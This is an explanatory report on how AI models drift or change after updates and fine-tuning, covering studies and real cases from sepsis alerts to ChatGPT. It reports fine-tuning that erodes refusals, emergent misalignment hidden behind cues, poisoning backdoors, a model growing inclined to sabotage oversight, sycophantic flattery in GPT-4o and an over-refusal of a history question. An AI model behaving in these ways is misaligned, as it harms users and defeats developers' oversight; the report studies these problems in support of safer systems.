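A lender that checked only average accuracy would approve the update in both cases. But in the worst case, 90 applicants whom the old model judged correctly would now get the wrong decision. People also learn from experience when to rely on a model, and an update can make that experience misleading. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) argues that such reversals erode users' trust and make people and AI less effective as a team.

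Some churn arises because different models can fit the same training data equally well, and has little to do with what the new data contain. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the cases on which equally good models disagree often include most of the cases whose predictions change after an update. Before an update, a lender could therefore look for cases on which such models disagree and have a person review them.

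Developers can also reduce churn directly by training the new model to imitate the old one, or by keeping both versions and combining their predictions, as Adam and colleagues propose. But a new model kept close to the old one may repeat some of the old model's mistakes.

### Harmless examples, weaker safeguards

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models may stop refusing after other businesses fine-tune them for their own purposes. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and on Llama-2-7b-Chat, a Meta model with downloadable parameters. They fine-tuned both on widely used collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the companies' own policies prohibit, and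 GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst rating.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (text) | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly (text) | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | not tested | not tested | 0.0 | 18.8 |

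The starting figures differ because each data set came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may lose its earlier safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally did more damage to safety. Adding 250 examples of proper refusals to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%.

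Later work has found the same problem in somewhat newer models. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on school-level maths problems substantially weakened the refusals of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did. Both are small models from 2024, so the effect may differ in size in today's largest models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that directs a harmful request towards a refusal, which would make safety easy to restore as well as easy to lose.

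### Narrow training, broad effects

The models in those tests became more willing to help with harmful requests, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues found a model that gave harmful answers to innocent questions. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with the intentions or values it was meant to follow.

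The controls in the original study suggest that the model learned more than a coding habit. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the original team had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions it had chosen in advance.

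*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI, reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice. For each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, the researchers generated 6,000 questions with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. After training on wrong car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder for developers to spot when checking their data.

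The effect varies widely across other models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect of insecure code on GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets, including wrong advice, and found no clear link between a model's size and how much its behaviour changed. They scored changes in eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

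The two newest models in that comparison changed least, but this is weak evidence that newer models are immune. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, a common, low-compute method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. In Qwen3.8-27B, the add-on reached one important component in only 16 of 64 layers, which may explain why the training had so little effect. Ministral-3-14B also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its high score may reflect lost competence.

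A single overall score can miss much of what has changed. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, yet the separate measure of discrimination rose by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, and found that at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20 in 68% of the pairs. A developer relying on the standard score could treat two quite different updates as equivalent.

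### Why would bad code lead to bad advice?

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation based on characters, or personas. A language model learns from text by and about many kinds of people, some of them malicious. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious or mocking character, so strengthening such a character helps the model fit the new examples. This also makes the character's other behaviour more likely to appear.

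To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people can try to interpret. One feature was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it reduced such answers in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, and strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

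Two other studies suggest that the vulnerability exists before anyone fine-tunes the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the persona structure from a model that had not yet become misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If that holds more widely, a developer could identify risky questions before fine-tuning.

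The persona account is not settled. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and found little evidence of a stable internal signature. Domingues and colleagues note that rival explanations rest on different data, models and methods, so existing results can't show which is right.

### Fixes that work on the standard questions

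One remedy is to stop training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and looked for the last copy that was still aligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, this copy had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. But on prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour, the early copy of one large model, Qwen3-235B, did about as badly as the fully trained one.

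Another remedy is to train the model on good data afterwards. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment score of their insecure-code model to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code, and to 0.5% with a similar amount of correct health advice. *An Emergent Mirage* also reports that misalignment disappeared after a few good examples, but attributes much of this quick recovery to a difference in answer length between the two data sets.

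Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such repairs remove the problem or only hide it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples, the rate rose to 25%. It was still 22.3% when only a fifth of the training data was insecure code. In GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were 43.3% and 31.2%.

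The cue does not have to involve code. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Training on good data afterwards had the same weakness. A model fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when the prompt contained a coding cue. A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, to make the model less likely to adopt it in general. The instruction then became a cue for misbehaviour, as did instructions with a similar form but the opposite meaning. Anthropic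 has used inoculation prompting to train its models. Dubiński and colleagues found that conditions closer to Anthropic's training reduced the hidden misalignment but did not eliminate it.

These remedies often make bad behaviour rarer even when the cue is present, so they can still be worth using. However, they make a clean test result weaker evidence, because a tester has to guess which cues to include.

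### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, which transfers some of the larger model's abilities at low cost. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that the output can carry other traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but after fine-tuning it names cats as its favourite animal more often.

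This usually works when the two models start from the same base model, as in the owl version of the experiment that *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes. A proposed explanation is again that the same parameters produce both the digits and the word "cat". The instruction slightly changes which digits the teacher picks, and training the student towards the same digits also makes "cat" more likely. Nief and colleagues cite consistent work by Schrodi and colleagues, in which the effect disappeared once training ignored the digits on which teacher and student would have differed.

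Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. In one test, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure reached 50.4% with the best size of LoRA add-on, but only if the system prompt was the same as in training. With the system prompt removed, it was 12.9%. Much smaller or larger add-ons transferred the trait less well, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead of an add-on.

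They call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA in their title, but it still matters because many businesses use LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Results from other studies are mixed. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for a more complex opinion such as "AI is superior to humans". *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that preferences for animals and faces passed between models that handle images as well as text, and that more training data strengthened the transfer.

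Schreiber and Goldstein report that Cloud and colleagues saw misalignment spread in the same way as the harmless fondness for wolves. Such training data contains only numbers, so a developer could read all of it without noticing the misalignment.

### Training on a model's own output

The web contains a growing amount of AI-written text, and future models will learn from some of it. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues warned in *Nature* that models trained on the output of earlier models would lose touch with real data and degrade, which they called model collapse. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes the main language experiment from the 2023 version of that work. Shumailov's team fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125M, on real text, then fine-tuned each later version on text the previous version generated. Perplexity on real text rose at first, then settled at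 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

When each model trains on text written by the previous one, rare material disappears first. Suppose a phrase occurs in one sentence out of 1,000, and each model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the last. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, there is a 37% chance that the first batch will not contain the phrase, and then no later model can learn it. After ten generations, the chance that it has vanished is about 84%. If every model also trained on the original 1,000 sentences, the phrase could never disappear completely.

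In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing training data with AI-written text and adding that text to the existing data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories, and each model then wrote a new collection of the same size for its successor. When the new stories replaced the old ones, errors on the original kind of story rose with each generation. When the researchers kept all the earlier stories and added the new ones, errors stayed level or fell. Because these models had more data, the researchers also ran a version in which the AI-written collection grew just as fast but the original stories were removed. Errors still rose, though more slowly than when each new collection replaced the last.

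They also proved the result for a simple linear model. If new data replace old, each generation adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, generation i adds an amount proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first model. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) calls this surprising, because the original data make up only a tenth of the training set by the tenth generation and a hundredth by the hundredth.

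A model that avoids collapse may still do worse than one trained on real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that this can happen when a model trains on real data plus a large accumulation of AI-generated data. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves that collapse is unavoidable in its setting if training uses only generated data. It also finds that later models stay very close to the first one only if training uses far less generated data than real data. The children's stories themselves came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment did not test how a model drifts from human writing.

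Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Two teams looked at the same graph, which showed a model's error doubling and then levelling off, and one called it collapse while the other took it as evidence that collapse had been avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions assume developers throw away their real data after each training round, which they don't. They consider the loss of rare cases a more serious threat. One of Gerstgrasser's own experiments supports this view: image models trained on accumulated data still drew varied faces, but seemed to stop drawing details such as glasses. A model could lose a minority dialect in this way while its average error barely changed.

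### How little data it takes

Poisoning a model may take very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included a few contaminated documents. These were meant to make the models write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared, and behave normally otherwise. About 250 documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A hundred documents were too few. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. The figure may not hold for more complex behaviour or larger models, since gibberish is a fairly harmless goal and these models are far smaller than the leading ones.

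Equally small amounts of training data can change a model's behaviour by accident. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is all public. About 250 of the roughly 940,000 examples in one stage of training taught it to correct questions that made false claims about inventors, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject the claims in similarly worded questions even when they were true. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing those examples, or adding similar questions with true claims, reduced the error. Tülu 3 also responded to prompts containing formal words such as "elucidate" by writing computer code, because most of the training examples with that word came from a single coding collection.

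### What the experiments leave open about released systems

Many of these results come from unusual conditions. Researchers often train on data that is bad throughout, run each experiment once, and choose small models because they are cheap. Commercial developers mix data from many sources, train in several stages, test each version and can discard any that fail. Wang and colleagues tested more realistic conditions by training a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. They found no broad misalignment, but the model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. Dubiński and colleagues found that diluting bad examples with good ones made misalignment hard to detect, and they caution that developers who collect data from many sources will probably do this.

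Murray and colleagues provide direct evidence that unintended behaviour gets past release testing. They built an automated tool that searched for it in released models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 5 + 8 = 13 incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. GPT-5.1 refused to answer a genuine educational question about the Holocaust. Small changes of wording reduced the failures only slightly, so they were not one-off accidents. But because the tool was designed to find failures, its success rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary users met them. The companies' training data are private, so the researchers could not trace these failures to their causes as they did with Tülu 3.

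None of these experiments measured how often a developer's own tests catch a harmful change before release. Some faulty updates have reached the public, but nobody can calculate the share that gets through because the number that developers stopped in time is unknown.

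## Records of systems in use

Records of live systems cover patients and customers who can come to harm, staff with little time to investigate, and the delay before anyone acts, all of which experiments leave out. However, they lack a controlled comparison. If a hospital's model raises more alarms in the month a new disease arrives, nobody can observe the same hospital in the same month without the disease, so the cause remains partly a matter of judgement. The records also include only the failures that somebody noticed and wrote about.

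### Sepsis alerts in the pandemic

Epic Systems, which supplies record software to hospitals, also sells a model that warns staff about sepsis by giving each patient a score from 0 to 100. The researcher Karandeep Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours, and that the university's hospital alerted staff at a score of 6. This low threshold produces many false alarms even when the scores are accurate, because 94 of every 100 patients who score 6 should not develop sepsis in that time.

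In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported too many of them. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and attribute them to changes in the patients' demographic characteristics. They add that the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A change in demographics alone would be covariate shift, but a change in how fever relates to sepsis is concept drift. Their letter has no measurements that could distinguish the two. One of its authors chaired the committee that switched the model off, so the account is first-hand but not independent.

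Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted at most one alert per patient per day. The hospitals belonged to four health systems, including Michigan's.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
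| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column occurred because hospitals had cancelled elective operations, which removed many patients who were unlikely to trigger an alert. Even if none of those patients would have triggered one, their absence would have raised the figure only to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than before or whom the model misjudged.

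Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so their figures can't show whether it had deteriorated. They point out that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many alerts may have been correct warnings about very ill patients. They add that even accurate alerts can disrupt an understaffed ward, and that procedures designed for bacterial sepsis may not suit COVID-19. The pause may therefore have been sensible whether or not the model had deteriorated.

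Michigan acted within weeks because the staff who must answer alerts notice when there are too many. Missed cases are much harder to notice. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an earlier test of the same model at a large academic hospital. The model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, while raising alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* identifies the hospital as Michigan's and dates the data, from almost 40,000 stays, to 2018 and 2019. The model was therefore missing most cases before the pandemic, and it took a research study to establish this. It is unclear whether drift caused those misses, because the model may never have worked well there.

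### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. It aimed to match the official figure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which usually came out about two weeks later, so its accuracy could be checked sooner and more publicly than that of most prediction systems.

Google's engineers chose the search terms by comparing 50 million candidates with only 1,152 past data points, so some terms probably matched by chance or because they were popular in winter. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season, and Google updated it that year. The updated version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. The problem became widely known only in February 2013, about 18 months after the overestimates began, when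 *Nature* reported that the estimates were more than double the CDC's.

Google suggested that alarming news coverage in the winter of 2012 had caused the errors in Flu Trends by leading healthy people to search for flu. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, doubt that this was the main cause. They think there was unlikely to have been more coverage than during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 or swine flu in 2009. The estimate was also already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, a year before the errors that drew attention.

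They suspect changes to Google's search service. Google announced in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever". Suppose that when there were 10,000 flu searches, 1% of doctor visits used to be for flu. If suggestions add 5,000 searches, a fixed model estimates 1.5%, although no more people are ill. This is concept drift, because the same number of searches now corresponds to less flu.

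The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the errors, as one would expect if suggestions were inflating them. But Google never published the 45 search terms in its model, so outsiders couldn't rerun the model. Worried readers and a changed search page may both have contributed to the errors.

In 2013 Google changed the model to dampen spikes linked to media coverage. The next season's estimates were too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and the peak was about 30% above the CDC's. The average error was 0.21 percentage points, hardly better than the 0.23 that Lazer and colleagues obtained from old CDC figures and the time of year. When they combined Flu Trends with the CDC data and corrected for Flu Trends' recent errors, the average error fell to 0.09 points. One season of national data was too short to rule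 out chance, but the improvement was statistically significant across ten regions. Regular recalibration against the CDC's reports would probably have removed much of the error, even if nobody had identified its cause.

### Banks in 2020

*The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports a Bank of England survey of 26 banks, which held about 88% of UK bank assets. In August 2020, around 35% (about nine banks) said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models. Bholat and colleagues think the likely cause was large economic changes, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance (lenders letting borrowers postpone payments). They add that traditional models also needed recalibrating.

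Forbearance also distorts the data a bank uses to check its models. Suppose a model predicts 30 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, but 80 of them become unable to pay. If the bank grants 60 of the 80 a payment break, it records only 20 defaults, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

The survey is broader than the hospital case but gives little detail. Banks could describe an effect only as small or large, and their answers don't show which models performed worse, how staff noticed, or whether customers lost out. Bholat and colleagues say that more research is needed to gauge how much the affected models mattered to the banks. Half of the banks said that machine learning had become more important to their future, and none said less, so they evidently did not see the drop in performance as a reason to abandon it. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of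 machine learning models* recommends more continuous monitoring and validation in place of one-off tests.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the fourth in its series. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI, compared with 75% in 2024, though the mix of firms and the scope of the questions have changed. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), reports that outside suppliers provide 39% of the firms' AI systems and 53% of those the firms consider most material.

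Bholat and colleagues warned in 2020 that banks find outsourced models harder to understand and monitor. A bank can recalibrate a model it built, but it may have to ask the supplier to correct one it bought, and the supplier can also change that model without being asked. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms in the FCA's 2026 tests had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed.

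### When the developer changes the model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure in more detail. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, the developer scores them with a weighted mix of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included changes meant to better use fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept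 sycophancy in check.

Extra data can reverse what a model learns. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the main training signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Once the ratings' weight passes one third, training pushes the model towards flattery.

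Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users, and both gave good results. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The trial was the kind of controlled comparison that the hospitals and banks lacked, but its result was misleading. OpenAI judges such trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial shared a bias with the new training signal.

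Detection was fast compared with the other cases. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, its monitoring and users' feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It calls its account of the cause an early assessment. Each change in the release had looked beneficial on its own, so the fault may lie in the combination. The company acknowledged risks to mental health and a risk of emotional over-reliance, but did not estimate how many people were harmed.

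Outside researchers can measure such changes but usually can't see what caused them. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Said correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Wrote code that passed its tests exactly as delivered | 52.0 | 10.0 |
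| Wrote code that passed once researchers removed any added text | 52.0 | 70.0 |
| Answered multi-step questions correctly in a search program | 1.2 | 37.8 |
| Answered US medical licensing questions correctly | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| Answered opinion-poll questions at all | 97.6 | 22.1 |
| Answered sensitive questions that it should refuse | 21.0 | 5.0 |
| Answered those questions when a prompt tried to trick it | 78.0 | 31.0 |

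By June GPT-4 was harder to trick into answering sensitive questions, but it had also nearly stopped answering opinion polls. Its accuracy on the medical questions fell by about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Random variation can't account for changes of this size. Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion poll, and 2.8% of answers differed between runs for one version and 7.0% for the other, compared with 27% between the March and June versions.

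Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study found a change in GPT-4's behaviour, which many readers mistook for a loss of ability. The code results support this. The June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that stopped it from running, but the code itself was correct more often than before.

Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the arithmetic results because the first version of the study tested only prime numbers. They added 500 composite numbers (products of smaller numbers) and found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite", so neither was really checking. Chen and colleagues then published a version with 500 primes and 500 composites, in which the March model still scored 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

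The choice of composites may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to prevent easy answers. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in 5 or an even digit. If the March model got nearly every prime right, a score of 84% means that it got roughly 70% of the composites right, close to the share that can be identified from the last digit. It may have identified the easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest, so the update probably reduced its mathematical ability less than the headline figures suggest.

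For a business that has built a product on the model, however, changed behaviour can do as much harm as lost ability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and note that software can break when the model it relies on changes. A program that ran GPT-4's code without a clean-up step would have worked about half the time in March and a tenth of the time in June.

The March and June versions were dated snapshots, so customers could choose between them and compare them. Other changes have no label. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as one that materially affects how a deployed system behaves towards users without matching public disclosure. The definition includes changes to a safety filter, or to the rule that decides which model handles a request, even if no model's parameters change.

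In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers put the same questions to Claude models every day for about a month. On six days in September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as the end of August instead of January. On those days it wrote comments about 16% longer and gave proposed reforms lower scores, while its scores for presidential actions hardly changed. The researchers suspect that a different model or configuration was running under the same name. A model's statement about its own cutoff is unreliable, but here it coincided with measurable differences. Users of the chat interface could have noticed the change only by asking the model about itself.

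*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 changed dramatically between mid-August and early October 2025, even though the researchers tested it through the same programming interface. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* also reports large differences between the programming interface and the chat website, which OpenAI presents as identical or very close. A regulator or hospital that tests a model through one may therefore learn little about how it behaves through the other.

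### Why the official record is thin

For most medical equipment, the official record consists of reports and recalls. A hospital or maker reports that a device has failed or hurt someone, investigators look for a pattern, and the maker corrects or withdraws the product. This works for an infusion pump that stops during treatment, because a nurse sees it stop, the pump has a serial number, and other pumps from the same batch may have the same fault.

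Staff have much less to report when a model's performance declines gradually. Suppose its sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. Among 1,000 ill patients, it now misses 200 instead of 100, but each miss looks like earlier ones. No single error is evidence of drift, because only the rate has changed. An investigator can't work out that rate from a report of one event, and would also need to know how many ill patients the model had assessed.

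Most misses are never reported, so a small number of reports is weak evidence that there were few failures. Suppose staff trace one miss in five back to the model and report one in ten of those. The hospital would then send about two reports a year before the decline and four after it. That increase would hardly stand out, because a hospital that averages two reports a year would send four or more in about one year in seven by chance. A smaller hospital with 50 extra missed patients would have a better than one in three chance of sending no extra reports.

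Recalls can also miss drift. They work best for a fault that every copy of a product shares, such as a bad software update. A locked model that has drifted is identical to the version the regulator examined, and it may fail at one hospital while working well at the next. The cause may also lie outside the product. Finlayson and colleagues list routine changes that can disrupt a model, such as an update to a record system that redefines a variable, a more sensitive blood test, or a payment rule that encourages doctors to record sepsis more often. Hospital staff would have little reason to report any of these as a device failure. Harvey (2026) argues in *Sharp focus* that a medical model's performance can decline unnoticed for months.

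Some AI systems do not appear in official records. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* explains that Epic's sepsis tool did not have to pass FDA review before hospitals used it. About 170 hospitals and care providers had installed it, but no rule required anyone to report centrally when it led to poor patient care. Michigan's decision to pause the alerts is on record because its staff published it.

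A survey can reveal errors that nobody reported. ECRI (2026), an American non-profit that works on patient safety, asked 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, about AI errors in the past year. Thirty-one per cent had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

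These figures can't measure drift, because the survey did not separate tools that had got worse from tools that had made the same mistakes since installation. People who had seen an error may also have been more likely to respond. The most common tools were ambient scribes, which write up a consultation from its audio, so many of the errors may be isolated mistakes in single notes. The large share of unsure answers is more informative, because most respondents had jobs that include knowing about such errors. If a third of them can't tell whether their organisation's AI has made a mistake, the shortage of formal reports is unsurprising.

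ECRI published the survey when it expanded its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports of faulty medical technology since 1972. The network now explicitly accepts suspected AI errors, including those that staff caught before they reached a patient. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI investigates each case, tells the sender what it found, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators when it identifies a risk. Including near misses should bring in more cases, since staff can report a wrong output without having to show that it hurt anyone.

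The network still depends on a person recognising that an individual output was wrong. It could catch an invented drug allergy in a scribe's notes, or a fault that several hospitals notice after an update. But a hospital would have to compare a model's past predictions with patients' final diagnoses to discover that the model now misses a fifth of ill patients instead of a tenth.

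## What general frameworks and laws recommend

Incident reports rarely reveal a gradual decline, so general AI frameworks rely on the organisations that build and use these systems to look for it. NIST's framework groups its advice under four functions: Govern (deciding who is responsible), Map (working out where a system will operate and what could go wrong), Measure and Manage. Its online companion, the Playbook, suggests actions for each function. Most of the actions that concern drift are in the *Measure* and *Manage* chapters.

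### The NIST steps for one imagined system

Suppose a gas company receives 200 reports of a gas smell a day. A model reads each report and marks it urgent, so that an engineer visits within an hour, or routine, so that one visits within a day. It marks about 40 reports as urgent, and about 10 of the 200 are dangerous leaks. In tests before release, the model marked 98% of dangerous leaks as urgent.

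Under Measure 1.1, NIST recommends defining acceptable limits for a system's performance and the corrections to make when it goes beyond them. The Playbook covers every kind of AI and gives no figures, so the company has to choose its own. Suppose it decides that the model must mark at least 95% of dangerous leaks as urgent, and that staff will investigate whenever the model misses four or more in a week. With about 70 dangerous leaks a week, a model that still marks 98% of them as urgent would trigger an investigation in about 5% of weeks, or two or three times a year. A model that had fallen to 95% would trigger an investigation in about 47% of weeks, so the company would have a 71% chance of noticing the decline within two weeks.

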